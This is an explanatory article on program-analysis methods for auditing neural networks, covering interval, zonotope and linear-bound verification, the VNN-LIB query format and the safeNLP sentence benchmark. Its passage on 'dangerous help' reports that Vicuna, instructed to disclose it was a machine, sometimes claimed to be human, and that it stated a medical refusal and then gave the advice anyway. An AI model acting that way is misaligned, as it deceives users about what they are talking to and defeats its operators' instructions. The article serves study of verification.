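# Program analysis methods for auditing neural networks

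## What program analysis does, and why a neural network can be treated as a program

Program analysis is the branch of computer science that establishes what a program can do over all its possible inputs. Its tools check for crashes, security holes and wrong results without running the program on every input, which is rarely feasible. A program that reads two 64-bit numbers, for example, has about 3.4 × 10^38 possible inputs. Since about 2010, researchers have adapted these tools to neural networks, the systems of learned arithmetic behind image recognition and today's language models. Developers usually check a network by testing it on a finite set of examples. Singh, Laurel and colleagues (2025) point out in *Safety and Trust in Artificial Intelligence with Abstract Interpretation* that such testing guarantees nothing about inputs outside the set, which a network in use may encounter often.

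Program analysis and neural networks both go back to Alan Turing. In 1948 he described "unorganized machines", a simple ancestor of neural networks, and in 1949 he proved that a short program for the factorial function always stops and always gives the right answer. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (Albarghouthi, 2021) observes that proofs about programs and neural networks still follow Turing's pattern of establishing a small fact about each instruction, then joining these facts into a proof about the whole.

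A three-line program is enough to show the main ideas.

```
y = x
z = x - y
r = 1 / (z + 1)
```

Suppose x can be any number from 0 to 1, and someone wants to know whether the last line can ever divide by zero. A tester would try 0.2, 0.7 and a few other values, see no crash, and still not know for certain whether the other values are safe. An interval analysis runs the program once on the whole range and keeps only the lowest and highest possible values for each variable. After the first line, y lies between 0 and 1. For z, the analysis subtracts the largest y from the smallest x, then the smallest y from the largest x, and gets a range from −1 to 1. The divisor z + 1 therefore lies between 0 and 2, and the analysis issues a warning because that range includes zero.

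But the program cannot fail, because y is a copy of x, so z is always 0 and r is always 1. The intervals don't record that x and y are equal. The range from −1 to 1 is an *over-approximation*, a set that contains every value the program can produce and possibly some it can't. The warning is a *false alarm*, a report of an error that can never happen. If the last line were `r = 1 / (z + 2)`, the divisor would lie between 1 and 3, and the same analysis would prove that no x in the input range causes a division by zero.

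An analysis is *sound* if every property it reports as holding does hold. A verifier, a tool that tries to prove or refute such properties, is *complete* if, given enough time, it proves or refutes every property it checks. Interval analysis is sound but incomplete. On the original program, it can neither prove safety nor produce an input that causes a crash, so it should return "unknown".

A finer analysis that recorded that x and y are equal would settle this program, but no analysis can settle every program. For any program P that contains no division, we can write a new program that first runs P and then divides by zero. The new program divides by zero exactly when P finishes. A tool that could always tell whether a program divides by zero could therefore also decide whether any such P finishes, and Turing proved in the 1930s that no algorithm can do that. Rice's theorem extends the result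 to every property of program behaviour that some programs have and others lack. An automatic analyser must therefore sometimes run forever, give a wrong answer, or answer "unknown". Analysts of neural networks use both of the practical responses listed in Wellesley College's lecture slides *Rice's Theorem Meets Program Analysis* (2007): they restrict the kind of program and accept conservative approximations.

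### The methods and their record in software

Interval analysis is one case of a general theory, abstract interpretation. *Abstract interpretation* (Cousot and Cousot, 1977) showed that a range of program analyses that had looked unrelated share one construction. The analyst picks an *abstract domain*, the kind of set used to describe possible values (such as intervals, or the signs plus, minus and zero), and gives each operation a *transfer rule* that maps an abstract set of inputs to an abstract set of outputs. If every rule is sound, the chain of rules is also sound, but it can lose precision even when each rule is as precise as the domain allows. In the three-line program, each step was as tight as intervals allow, and the result was still too wide.

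A small mistake in a rule can also make an analysis unsound. Cousot's *A Formal Introduction to Abstract Interpretation* gives the example of a sign analysis that counts zero as positive. The rule "positive times negative is negative" then predicts a negative result for 0 × −1, but the actual result is 0.

Program analysis needs extra techniques to handle loops. Suppose x starts at 0 and a loop adds 1 to it an unknown number of times. A sign analysis finds "zero" at the start and "zero or positive" after one iteration, and further iterations don't change that result. The result is a *fixpoint*, an abstract set that another iteration leaves unchanged, so it covers any number of iterations. An interval analysis gets 0 to 1, then 0 to 2, and so on, and never reaches a fixpoint. *Widening* forces it to reach one by enlarging the set in a single step, for instance by replacing an upper bound that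 keeps growing with infinity.

Abstract interpretation succeeded in industry with Astrée, an analyser for C programs that a group in Paris began building in November 2001. According to École Normale Supérieure's *The Astrée Static Analyzer*, in November 2003 the tool proved that the Airbus A340's primary flight control software contains no run-time errors, such as divisions by zero or reads beyond the end of an array. The proof covered 132,000 lines and took an hour and twenty minutes on an ordinary PC, with no false alarms. Airbus used Astrée on the A380's flight control code at the end of 2004, a few months before the aircraft first flew.

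Getting to zero false alarms took a lot of manual work. In *A Static Analyzer for Large Safety-Critical Software* (2007, first presented in 2003), Blanchet, Cousot and colleagues started from an analyser that raised 1,200 false alarms on a program of that size. They tuned it on software that had run for ten years without a run-time error, so they could presume every alarm was false. They traced sample alarms to their cause, then rewrote a transfer rule or designed a new abstract domain, which reduced the count to 11, and to 3 on some versions of the program. The effort was worthwhile because somebody has to dismiss each false alarm by hand, and they estimated that a 5% rate on a few hundred thousand lines would take several person-years. Souyris and Delmas, both Airbus engineers, write in *Experimental Assessment of Astrée on Safety-Critical Avionics Software* that even the few alarms left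 on such programs must be eliminated. Astrée reached this precision on a narrow family of programs, with no recursion and no dynamic memory allocation. General-purpose analysers do much worse, usually raising false alarms on 10% to 20% of a program's basic operations, according to École Normale Supérieure.

Symbolic execution covers every input to the three-line program in a single run. King (1976), in *Symbolic Execution and Program Testing*, proposed it as a middle way between testing, which leaves untried inputs in doubt, and formal proof, which needs a precise specification. The program runs on a symbol, say α, in place of a number. Then y is α, z is α − α, which simplifies to 0, and r is 1 whatever the input. Where an IF statement could go either way depending on the symbol, the execution forks, and each copy carries a *path condition*, the list of assumptions about the input that lead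 down that path. If the inputs never affect which instructions run, one symbolic execution covers every input. For most programs, though, loops make the tree of paths infinite, and in King's system, EFFIGY, the user chose which branch to follow.

Solver-based checking expresses a question about a program as a list of constraints. A solver then either finds values that satisfy all of them or proves that none exist. The analyst writes each line of the program as an equation and adds the opposite of the desired property. In this example, the constraints are y = x, z = x − y, 0 ≤ x ≤ 1, and z + 1 = 0. No solution exists, so the program is safe. A solution would have been a *counterexample*, a concrete input that violates the property. Gurfinkel (2020), in *Symbolic Execution*, credits the solvers of the 2000s with making symbolic execution practical, since a solver can discard paths that no input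 could follow. Albarghouthi equates constraint-based methods with complete verification and abstraction-based methods with approximate verification. Complete verification takes more time because the number of cases can double with every branch.

Coverage testing runs a program on real inputs and measures how much of its structure they exercise, such as which statements ran and which branches went both ways. It does not attempt a proof. Some criteria can be demanding. Visser's *Testing Retrospective* lists a 1994 paper on modified condition/decision coverage, which requires tests to show that each condition in a compound decision can change the outcome on its own, and a prototype tool from the same year for 21 structural criteria. Measuring coverage reveals untested code, but high coverage can mislead. If the last line of the example read `r = 1 / (x - 0.5)`, a single test at x = 0.2 would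 execute every statement and miss the crash at 0.5.

An automatic repair tool starts from a known fault and searches for a small edit that removes it, then reruns the tests or the analysis to check that the rest of the program still works correctly. The repair is only as reliable as that check. For example, a patch passes every test if it returns the expected answer for each tested input, even if it returns nonsense for all others.

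### A network written out as code

Singh and colleagues write a small network as straight-line code, which has no loops. Here is a similar example with two inputs and one output.

```
a = x1 + x2
b = x1 - x2
p = max(0, a)
q = max(0, b)
score = p - 2*q
```

The variables are the network's *neurons*. The first two lines form a layer. Each neuron in it multiplies the inputs by fixed numbers called *weights*, here 1 or −1, and adds the results. Training sets the weights, which are then constants in the program. (Layers usually also add a constant called the *bias*, which is zero in this example.) The function max(0, x), called *ReLU*, acts as an if-statement that returns 0 if x is negative and x otherwise.

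Inputs of 0.2 and 0.3 make b negative, so q is 0 and the score is 0.5. Swapping the inputs makes b positive, and the score drops to 0.3. For positive inputs, the network computes x1 + x2 when x1 is smaller than x2 and 3·x2 − x1 when it is larger. Each combination of branches gives one linear formula, so the network computes a piecewise linear function.

Because of this structure, Rice's theorem does not apply to ReLU networks. A network with n ReLUs has at most 2^n combinations of branches and is linear within each one, so a checker could in principle check them all and decide any property that linear constraints can express. Singh and colleagues class network verification in general as undecidable, but robustness checking for feedforward ReLU networks as decidable and NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. Checking every combination is infeasible even for small networks,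 because 300 ReLUs allow about 10^90 of them.

The *transformer*, the architecture behind today's language models, can also be written as code. The model splits text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each as a list of numbers. Its distinctive operation, *attention*, moves information between tokens. The network computes a query, a key and a value from each token's numbers. It multiplies a token's query with the keys of the tokens it may draw on, which gives each of those tokens a relevance score. The *softmax* function turns the scores into positive shares that add up to 1, by taking the exponential of each score and dividing it by the sum of all the exponentials. The token then receives the average of the values, weighted by those shares. Ordinary layers follow, and the whole block repeats many times with different weights. This code is harder to analyse because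 attention multiplies quantities that both depend on the input, and because exponentials and divisions are not linear over any interval, so the network is no longer a patchwork of linear pieces.

Neural networks are easier to analyse than ordinary code in one respect, because a single pass through a network has no loops, which Blanchet and colleagues call by far the most delicate construct to analyse. Recurrent networks, an older design for text, do repeat the same layer, but only once per word, so Albarghouthi can unroll the loop before the analysis begins. When a language model writes a reply, however, it runs a full pass for every token until it produces an end marker, and nobody knows in advance how many passes that will take.

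In other respects, neural networks are harder to analyze than ordinary programs. Programmers divide code into functions and name their variables, and a name like `altitude` gives an analyst a fair idea of which values are plausible. Neurons have no such labels. Astrée's developers could design domains around digital filters because they knew that flight software contains them, and they could track relations between variables in small groups, four at a time on average. In a fully connected layer, every neuron depends on every neuron in the layer before, so there is no obvious way to divide them into small groups. Singh and colleagues also worry that, because neurons have no evident meaning, a correct proof that a network is safe may rest on features that no person would consider relevant.

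The number of branches also makes large networks hard to analyze. These networks have millions of neurons, and nearly all of the computation passes through nonlinear steps. According to Singh and colleagues, the classical domains work poorly on such networks, and researchers had to invent new ones.

More computing power cannot supply a missing specification, which is a precise statement of which outputs are allowed for which inputs. Turing could check his program against the mathematical definition of the factorial. Blanchet and colleagues needed no written specification because the C language determines what counts as an error, and their tool extracted the conditions to check from the source code. A neural network, however, can mistake a person for a cupboard without breaking any rule of arithmetic. Albarghouthi considers full correctness an unrealistic goal for such tasks, since people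 use deep learning precisely where they cannot define the task mathematically. They can still state partial properties, for instance that slightly brightening a photograph should not change its label. Albarghouthi is among those who think that choosing such properties is harder than verifying them.

Auditors use these methods to gather evidence for or against a stated property of a trained neural network. A verifier of the kind Singh and colleagues describe may prove the property and produce a certificate that others can check independently, or it may find a counterexample that anyone with access to the model can rerun. It may also return "unknown", which means only that the tool could not determine whether the property holds. Most such verifiers need the network's weights. For closed models, auditors have to use methods that sample the network's outputs, which give probabilistic guarantees.

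## Writing down the property to be checked

Before a verifier can run, someone has to write the property as a formula. Almost all of these formulas have one form: for every input x in a set X, the network's output f(x) satisfies a condition ψ. X is usually a box (a lower and an upper bound for each input), and ψ is usually a few linear inequalities on the outputs. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025) calls the requirement that x is in X a precondition and ψ a postcondition, as people who verify ordinary programs do.

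The running example from here on is a network with two inputs, x1 and x2, each between −1 and 1, and one output:

```
o = ReLU(x1 + x2) + ReLU(x1 - x2)
```

The network is small enough to solve by hand. If both ReLUs are active, x2 cancels and o = 2·x1, which is at most 2. If only one is active, o is x1 plus the absolute value of x2, which is also at most 2. If neither is active, o is 0. The true range of o is therefore 0 to 2, so the property to prove, o ≤ 2.5, holds with a margin of 0.5.

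Verifiers receive this property the other way round, as a description of a counterexample. In VNN-LIB, the standard language for such queries, the running example looks like this, apart from an opening line with the version number:

```
(declare-network f
  (declare-input  X real [2])
  (declare-output Y real [1]))
(assert (>= X[0] -1.0))
(assert (<= X[0] 1.0))
(assert (>= X[1] -1.0))
(assert (<= X[1] 1.0))
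(assert (> Y[0] 2.5))
```

The last line is the opposite of the desired property. The network is stored in a separate file in the ONNX format. If no input satisfies all five assertions, the verifier returns "unsat" (unsatisfiable), meaning it has proved the property. "Sat" means it has found a violation. With 1.5 in place of 2.5, the answer would be "sat", and x1 = 1, x2 = 0 would be a counterexample, since it gives an output of 2. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes the field's annual competition, which uses this convention for every query.

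People new to the format tend to find this confusing, and authors can make mistakes because they have to negate the property by hand. Take a classifier with ten classes that should always answer "3". The property is that class 3 outscores all nine others, so a counterexample is an input on which at least one of the nine scores as high as class 3 or higher. If the author writes "and" instead of "or", the verifier searches for an input on which all nine do, and "unsat" proves only that class 3 always outscores at least one other class. Contradictory input bounds are worse, because no input satisfies them and the verifier returns "unsat" for any network.

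### The kinds of property in use

Local robustness is the most common property to check. It holds when no input within a stated distance of a given input changes the network's answer. One benchmark in the 2026 competition uses photographs of German road signs, which come in 43 classes. Its 45 queries cover three networks and five distances, with three photographs for each combination. In each query, X contains every image whose pixel values all lie within the chosen distance of the original's, and ψ requires the network to give the original label. A proof covers a vast number of images, but they are all near-copies of one photograph.

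Closeness in pixel values is also a poor measure of whether two images show the same scene, because a small camera movement can change many pixels by a lot. Another benchmark instead bounds each pixel over a range of camera positions. Ladner and colleagues give a hundredth of a millimetre as an example of how far the camera moves.

Rules for a particular application can be closer to what engineers want. The oldest benchmark of this kind is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. It consists of 45 networks with 300 ReLUs each. Every network takes five measurements describing the distance, angles and speeds of the two aircraft, and scores five advisories (clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right). The system chooses the advisory with the lowest score. According to Cordeiro and colleagues, the engineers who designed the software wrote the original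 properties. Property 3 requires that if the intruder is directly ahead and moving towards the aircraft, the network does not advise "clear of conflict". The query expresses "directly ahead" and "moving towards" as intervals on the measurements, and a counterexample is an input in those intervals for which "clear of conflict" has the lowest score. The benchmark has ten properties. The first four apply to all 45 networks and the other six to one network each, making 186 queries in total.

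Properties are unusually easy to write for ACAS Xu because it has only five inputs, each is a physical quantity, and experts already knew which situations were dangerous. Even so, Property 3 concerns only one advisory at one moment. Proving that a series of advisories keeps two aircraft apart requires a model of how the aircraft move between advisories, as well as the network.

A network is *monotone* in an input if raising that input never lowers the output. Some databases use a network to estimate how many records a search will match, and a competition benchmark requires that a larger input never gets a smaller estimate. The running example is monotone in x1 but not in x2, because raising x2 from −1 to 0 with x1 at 0 lowers o from 1 to 0.

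Checking monotonicity means comparing two runs of the same network. The first version of VNN-LIB could not express this directly because it allowed only one network, with one input and one output. Researchers worked around the format's limits by changing the network. One team added a connection that copies the inputs to the output layer, so that it could compare the output with a linear function of the input. Another team needed sines and cosines to state the limits of a power grid. The format lacked these functions, so the team built the formulas into the network. Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026), in *VNN-LIB 2.0*, object that after such a change the verified file is no longer the one that runs in deployment. Merging copies of a network to compare their runs also stops the solver from reusing in one copy the bounds it has found in the other.

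Their new version allows several networks in a query. This is the core of a monotonicity check on x1 in the running example, with the bounds on the inputs left out:

```
(declare-network f
  (declare-input  X real [2])
  (declare-output Y real [1]))
(declare-network g
  (equal-to f)
  (declare-input  U real [2])
  (declare-output V real [1]))
(assert (<= X[0] U[0]))
(assert (== X[1] U[1]))
(assert (> Y[0] V[0]))
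```

The line `equal-to` declares that f and g are the same model. Replacing it with `isomorphic-to` declares two networks with the same structure and different weights, such as a model before and after engineers round its weights to save memory. The property might then be that the two outputs never differ by more than 0.1. The same mechanism can express *global robustness*, which requires similar outputs for any two similar inputs. VNN-LIB 2.0 queries can also refer to values in hidden layers, which an auditor needs for any property about a model's internal workings. The 2026 competition included 50 monotonicity queries and 50 two-network queries on ACAS Xu that exist only in the new format.

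### Verification as a programming-language problem

Cordeiro and colleagues argue that the field has focused on fast solvers and neglected the languages for stating properties. Local robustness can be written in one line of mathematics, but the VNN-LIB file for a small image takes a couple of thousand lines because every pixel needs its own bounds. When they wrote, VNN-LIB had no formal grammar or defined meaning, so users could not reliably check that a file expressed what they intended. ONNX had the same weakness. Its documentation described convolution, a basic operation in image networks, in one sentence with no mathematics.

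VNN-LIB 2.0, which shares an author with that critique, addresses part of it. The language now has a grammar, a type system and a formal meaning, all of which its designers defined in the proof assistant Agda. It still has no formal account of ONNX, but it specifies where one would fit. Files remain long because each assertion constrains one number at a time.

For this reason, Cordeiro and colleagues favour higher-level languages that compile to such queries. They describe two prototypes, CAISAR and Vehicle, that let a user define "the perturbed image keeps its label" once and apply it to a whole dataset. Vehicle can also turn the same definition into a training objective, which guards against training a network for one version of a property and verifying another.

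A harder problem is that networks take numbers, while the properties people care about concern things in the world. Suppose a program encodes "No" as 0 and "Yes" as 1. The query can state that the input is 0 or 1, but every "or" multiplies the verifier's work. People therefore usually write 0 ≤ x ≤ 1, which also allows values such as 0.97 that represent neither answer. Cordeiro and colleagues call this mismatch between the numbers and what they represent the *embedding gap*. To prove something about a whole program, they first need to show that the network satisfies a property over numbers, which is the only step solvers handle. From that they need to show that the network, together with its encoding and decoding, satisfies a property over real things, and from that, that the surrounding program does what it should.

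Their argument is convincing when it comes to mistranslation. A compiler that negates properties automatically would prevent the "and"/"or" mistake above. But no language can determine which inputs matter. As they acknowledge, a specification should cover the inputs a network will receive in use, and in most cases nobody can define that set precisely. The usual substitute is a small region around each training example.

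### Boxes around sentences

The substitute works tolerably for images, since a slightly altered photograph is still a photograph, but text has no in-between values. Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2024) built the safeNLP benchmark on the method in *NLP Verification* to try to apply the same idea to sentences. One of its two datasets contains 6,800 variations on the question "Are you a robot?" and similar-looking sentences that don't ask it. This dataset was motivated by new rules that require chatbots to disclose that they are not human. The other contains medical and non-medical queries, for chatbots that should not give medical advice.

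Each specification starts from one sentence that the system must recognise, such as "Can u tell me if you are a chatbot?". Software generates variants by adding typos, dropping or reordering words, and using a language model to rephrase the sentence. Another model, Sentence-BERT, turns each variant into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that should be close to the embeddings of sentences with similar meanings. The specification is the smallest 30-dimensional box that contains all these embeddings. The verifier must prove that a small classifier with 128 ReLUs gives every point in the box the label "asks about identity".

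Most of those points match no sentence. A proof for such a box is mathematically sound, but its practical value depends on how many real sentences the box contains. Casadio and colleagues measured this by generating 144,500 new variants of the robot questions and counting how many fell inside any of the boxes. They compared boxes built from word-level variants with cubes of two sizes around each sentence. The proof rates below come from ERAN, an approximate verifier, on a classifier without special training.

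| Kind of box | Boxes proved | New variants inside a box |
|---|---|---|
| Cube, 0.005 in each direction | 88.67% | 1.95% |
| Cube, 0.05 in each direction | 0.00% | 38.47% |
| Box around word-level variants | 1.80% | 47.67% |

The boxes that are easiest to prove contain almost no sentences. A complete verifier, Marabou, raised the proof rate for the word-level boxes to 11.69%, and training the classifier on those boxes raised it to 45.12%. More than half of the new variants still fell outside every box, even though they were only typos and word-level edits of the sentences used to build the boxes. Questions that people phrase in their own way would probably fall outside the boxes more often.

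A box can also contain sentences that don't belong in it. When Casadio and colleagues had a language model rephrase a question about whether the user was talking to a human, one result was "Do you take pleasure in having a conversation with someone?", which is not about identity. If its embedding lies in a proved box, the classifier is guaranteed to get it wrong. The proof also covers only the classifier, which has about 4,000 weights. Sentence-BERT, which has 22 million, computes the embeddings, and nobody has verified it. An auditor can run the classifier on any particular sentence, so the proof is useful only for sentences that nobody has tried, and the auditor doesn't know whether those fall inside a box.

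### "Gives no dangerous help"

An auditor of a general chatbot would like to prove something much broader than how it answers questions about being a robot, for instance that it gives no dangerous help. The set X is easy to define, for example as all prompts of up to 100 tokens, although a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows about 10^500 of them. The condition ψ is harder to define because it has to separate dangerous replies from harmless ones as sequences of tokens. A list of forbidden words would not be enough, because the same instructions can appear in other words, in another language, or in pieces that look innocent one by one. Some replies are harmless to one reader and dangerous to another, so the tokens alone do not determine whether a reply is dangerous. There is no formal definition of "dangerous" like the range of angles that defines "directly ahead", so proposals for AI with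 guaranteed safety have to find one or do without.

Any computer program that labels replies as dangerous or not is a formal statement of the property, so formal statements do exist, but people have no good reason to accept any of them as the meaning of "dangerous". Three common ways of handling this difficulty all involve proving something else instead.

One option is to verify a small filter instead of the chatbot, and Casadio and colleagues suggest using verified classifiers this way. They told Vicuna, a 2023 chatbot with 13 billion parameters, to give a fixed answer whenever someone asked whether it was a machine. It scored about 55% on a measure that combines missed questions and false alarms, where 100% is perfect, and it claimed to be human at least five times. Their small classifiers scored between 75% and 93%, depending on the training method and the embedding model. Training one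 of them on the boxes raised the share of altered identity questions it caught from 72% to 95%, but also caused more false alarms. Today's chatbots would surely follow the instruction better, but they remain far too large for this kind of proof. However, a filter still needs examples of what to catch, and dangerous text is much harder to cover with examples than questions about whether the chatbot is a machine.

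Another option is to use a second model as the specification. The property is then that, for every prompt, a judge model rates the chatbot's answer as safe. VNN-LIB 2.0 can express properties that link two networks, and a competition benchmark already does something similar with images. A generator draws a road scene with a vehicle at a requested distance, a second network estimates that distance, and the verifier checks that the estimate agrees with the request. This makes the property exact, but the value of the proof depends on the judge being accurate. If the second network misjudges some pictures, the verifier can prove the property for a generator that draws vehicles in the wrong place. A judge of dangerous text would have the same weakness, and its mistakes would be harder to notice.

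The remaining option is to state a proxy, a precise property that correlates with the desired one. Casadio and colleagues describe a 2020 study in which Welbl and others verified that a model does not become more confident when someone deletes words from its input. This requirement is sensible and exact, but it is some way from safety. A closer proxy might be that the reply to any medical question contains a refusal. Casadio and colleagues prompted Vicuna to reply to such questions only that it was not authorised to give medical advice. In several cases it included that sentence and then gave the advice anyway, so a chatbot could be proven to include the refusal in every reply and still give medical advice.

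## Computing guaranteed bounds on a network's outputs

A verifier can prove that o never exceeds 2.5 in the running example by computing a range guaranteed to contain every possible output, then checking that the range's upper end is at most 2.5. *Bound propagation* computes such a range for every neuron, layer by layer. Bound propagation methods differ in the kind of set they use to describe possible values, which affects how far the computed range extends beyond the true one. In the running example, the true range of o is 0 to 2.

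They all rely on one condition from abstract interpretation. Let A be a description of a set, such as "x1 and x2 each lie between −1 and 1". Its *concretisation*, written γ(A), is the set of all values that fit the description, in this case a square of input pairs. Let f be one operation in the network and F its transfer rule. The rule is sound if, for every A:

```
f(γ(A)) ⊆ γ(F(A))
```

The left side is the set of results f produces from the members of γ(A). The symbol ⊆ means the right side contains all of them, so the right side over-approximates the left.

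This condition also lets sound rules be chained. If G is a sound rule for the next operation g, then g(f(γ(A))) ⊆ g(γ(F(A))) ⊆ γ(G(F(A))), so applying F and then G is sound for f followed by g. The verifier starts with a description that covers the whole input set X and applies the rules in order. If everything in the final set satisfies ψ, the property holds. Otherwise the answer is "unknown".

### Intervals

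An interval analysis keeps a lower bound l and an upper bound u for each neuron. For a weighted sum, the lower bound uses the lower bounds of inputs with positive weights and the upper bounds of inputs with negative weights. The upper bound does the reverse. ReLU maps the interval from l to u to the interval from max(0, l) to max(0, u). On the running example, with names for the intermediate values, this gives:

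```
a = x1 + x2    between -2 and 2
b = x1 - x2    between -2 and 2
p = ReLU(a)    between  0 and 2
q = ReLU(b)    between  0 and 2
o = p + q      between  0 and 4
```

As in the three-line program, the analysis ignores how the variables are related, so the final upper bound is twice the true maximum. The value of p reaches 2 only when x1 and x2 are both 1, and q reaches 2 only when x1 is 1 and x2 is −1. The last line adds the two maxima as if x2 could be 1 and −1 at once.

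One way to measure the lost precision is to shrink the input range until the proof succeeds. If x1 and x2 lie between −r and r, the interval bound is 4r, so it proves o ≤ 2.5 only for r up to 0.625, although the property holds for r up to 1.25. Singh and colleagues note that many verifiers still run an interval analysis first because it takes so little computation and resolves the easy queries.

Albarghouthi dates interval analysis of neural networks to 2018, but Singh and colleagues credit it to both a 2010 paper by Pulina and Tacchella and AI2, a 2018 tool by Gehr and others.

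### Zonotopes

AI2 was also the first tool to analyse neural networks with zonotopes, according to Albarghouthi. A zonotope analysis writes each neuron as a centre plus multiples of *noise terms*, unknowns that each lie between −1 and 1. Neurons can share noise terms, which lets the analysis track relations between them. In the running example, x1 = e1 and x2 = e2, so a = e1 + e2 and b = e1 − e2. A weighted sum of such expressions is another expression of the same kind, so the analysis loses no precision at affine layers. To find a neuron's range, the analysis adds up the absolute values of its coefficients, then subtracts the total from the centre to get the lower bound and adds it to get the upper bound.

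The analysis can lose precision at ReLU. If a neuron's input is never negative, the output expression equals the input expression, and if the input is never positive, the output is 0. Precision is lost when the neuron is *unstable*, meaning that its input can be negative or positive over the input set under study. The graph of ReLU then has a bend that a zonotope can't represent exactly, so the analysis has to enclose the graph in a parallelogram.

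DeepZ, a 2018 method by Singh and others, uses the parallelogram with the smallest area. Its lower edge is the line y = λx through the origin, and its upper edge is a parallel line through the point (u, u), which is y = λx + u(1 − λ). A steeper slope makes the parallelogram thinner, but the upper edge must not fall below 0 at x = l, where ReLU returns 0. Setting its height there to exactly 0 gives λ = u/(u − l). The rule for an unstable neuron is therefore:

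```
y = λ·x + η + η·e_new,    where λ = u/(u - l) and η = u(1 - λ)/2
```

The new noise term e_new moves y between the lower and upper edges, and η is half the distance between them. In the running example, l = −2 and u = 2 for both ReLUs, so λ and η are both 1/2:

```
p = (e1 + e2)/2 + 1/2 + e3/2
q = (e1 - e2)/2 + 1/2 + e4/2
o = p + q = 1 + e1 + e3/2 + e4/2
```

The e2 terms cancel, which removes the error from the interval analysis. The remaining coefficients add up to 2, so o lies between −1 and 3.

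The upper bound is still 1 too high. At x1 = 1 and x2 = 0, both ReLUs receive 1 and return 1, but each parallelogram allows values up to 1.5 there. The lower bound is worse than the interval bound because the parallelograms extend below zero. At x1 = −1 and x2 = 0, they allow −0.5 for each ReLU, although a ReLU never returns a negative number. Since both analyses are sound, the true range must lie in the overlap of their results, which is 0 to 3 and still too wide to prove o ≤ 2.5.

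DeepZ's parallelogram is a heuristic choice. Singh and colleagues explain that there is no single best zonotope rule for an unstable ReLU, because the overlap of two zonotopes is usually not a zonotope. Other sound parallelograms give better results on some networks and worse on others.

### Linear bounds and back-substitution

DeepPoly (2019) and CROWN (2018) give each neuron two linear formulas, one below it and one above it, as well as an interval. For an unstable ReLU, the formulas are:

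```
α·x  ≤  ReLU(x)  ≤  u/(u - l) · (x - l)
```

The upper line is the same as in DeepZ. The lower line no longer has to be parallel to the upper one and may have any slope α from 0 to 1. With α = 0, the lower bound excludes negative outputs.

The verifier then works backwards from the output. It replaces each neuron with its formula in terms of the previous layer and repeats this *back-substitution* until only the inputs are left. For an upper bound on o, the steps are:

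```
o  =  p + q
   ≤  (a/2 + 1) + (b/2 + 1)
   =  (x1 + x2)/2 + (x1 - x2)/2 + 2
   =  x1 + 2
   ≤  3
```

Stopping at the second line and putting in the largest values of a and b gives an upper bound of 4, the same as the interval analysis. The bound improves to 3 only when the formulas are written in terms of the inputs and x2 cancels. Both ReLUs are at least 0, so o lies between 0 and 3.

When a neuron has a negative weight, the verifier uses the neuron's lower formula to compute an upper bound on the output, and its upper formula to compute a lower bound. The formulas also depend on l and u, the bounds on the ReLU's input, so the verifier has to compute those first. In a deep network, it does this by running a separate back-substitution for every hidden neuron.

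Whether a proof succeeds can depend on the choice of α. DeepPoly and CROWN usually set α to either 0 or 1, whichever leaves the smaller area between the two lines. In the running example, both choices leave the same area but give different bounds on o. With α = 1 for both ReLUs, the lower bound on o is a + b = 2·x1, which can be as low as −2.

α-CROWN (2021) treats the slopes as parameters and adjusts them by gradient descent, the method that also trains networks. Any value from 0 to 1 is sound, so the search may stop at any point and still return a valid bound. Suppose the property is o ≥ x1, which is true of the running example. With slopes α1 and α2 for the two ReLUs, back-substitution gives:

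```
o - x1  ≥  (α1 + α2 - 1)·x1 + (α1 - α2)·x2
```

If both slopes are 0, or both are 1, the right side can fall to −1 and the proof fails. Setting both to 1/2 makes the right side 0 for every input, which proves the property. DeepZ also proves it, because its parallelograms have slope 1/2 here. Linear bounds are usually tighter than zonotopes in practice, but neither method is better on every query.

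This proof also depends on bounding o − x1 as a single expression. The separate ranges of o and x1 overlap, so comparing them would prove nothing. The same applies to classifiers. In a two-class network that Singh and colleagues work through by hand, the ranges of the two scores overlap under both zonotopes and linear bounds. But bounding the difference directly shows that the correct score exceeds the other by at least 0.11 with zonotopes and 0.2 with linear bounds, so both methods prove that the label can't change.

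Optimising the slopes doesn't help prove o ≤ 2.5. The upper bound, x1 + 2, uses only the upper lines, which have no free slope, so α-CROWN also returns an upper bound of 3.

### The same bounds from optimisation

Researchers in optimisation derived these formulas differently. They looked for the smallest margin, across all inputs in X, by which the correct class wins, and replaced each ReLU with linear inequalities to make the problem a linear program. Every linear program has a *dual*, a second problem whose feasible solutions each give a valid bound on the original problem's optimal value. In 2018, Wong and Kolter found a quick way to construct a feasible dual solution by working from the last layer to the first.

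Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) showed in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* that this procedure is the same as back-substitution. With slope u/(u − l) for the lower line, it reproduces Fast-Lin, a 2018 method that encloses ReLU in the same parallelogram as DeepZ. With a slope chosen separately for each neuron, it reproduces CROWN. *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (2018), which introduced CROWN, also applied the approach to smooth functions such as tanh and the sigmoid by bounding each curve with lines above and below it.

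### Errors that grow with depth

In an affine layer, interval analysis multiplies the interval widths by the absolute values of the weights, so positive and negative weights never cancel. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) states that after k layers the widths grow in proportion to ρ^k, where ρ is the long-run growth factor from multiplying repeatedly by the matrix of absolute weights.

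The error in interval analysis can grow quickly with depth. The first layer of the running example maps x1 and x2 to x1 + x2 and x1 − x2. Applying it twice gives 2·x1 and 2·x2, so ten such layers without ReLUs multiply each input by 32. For inputs between −1 and 1, the true output range is −32 to 32, but interval analysis doubles its bounds at every layer and gives −1,024 to 1,024. After twenty layers, its bounds are about a thousand times too wide. Zonotopes and linear bounds are exact here.

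Vorobyov and Ilyushin measured a similar effect in trained networks. They split CROWN's work across two graphics processors and used plain intervals for some hidden neurons to limit communication. On a digit classifier with two layers of 256 neurons, the final bounds matched those from ordinary CROWN to within rounding error. With four layers they differed by up to 5.64, and with six layers by up to 792. The bounds were still sound, but bounds that wide would rarely be enough to prove anything.

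Linear bounds also get worse with depth, though more slowly. Salman and colleagues point out that each loose bound on a hidden neuron widens the gap between the two lines around its ReLU, which loosens the bounds in every later layer.

### The convex relaxation barrier

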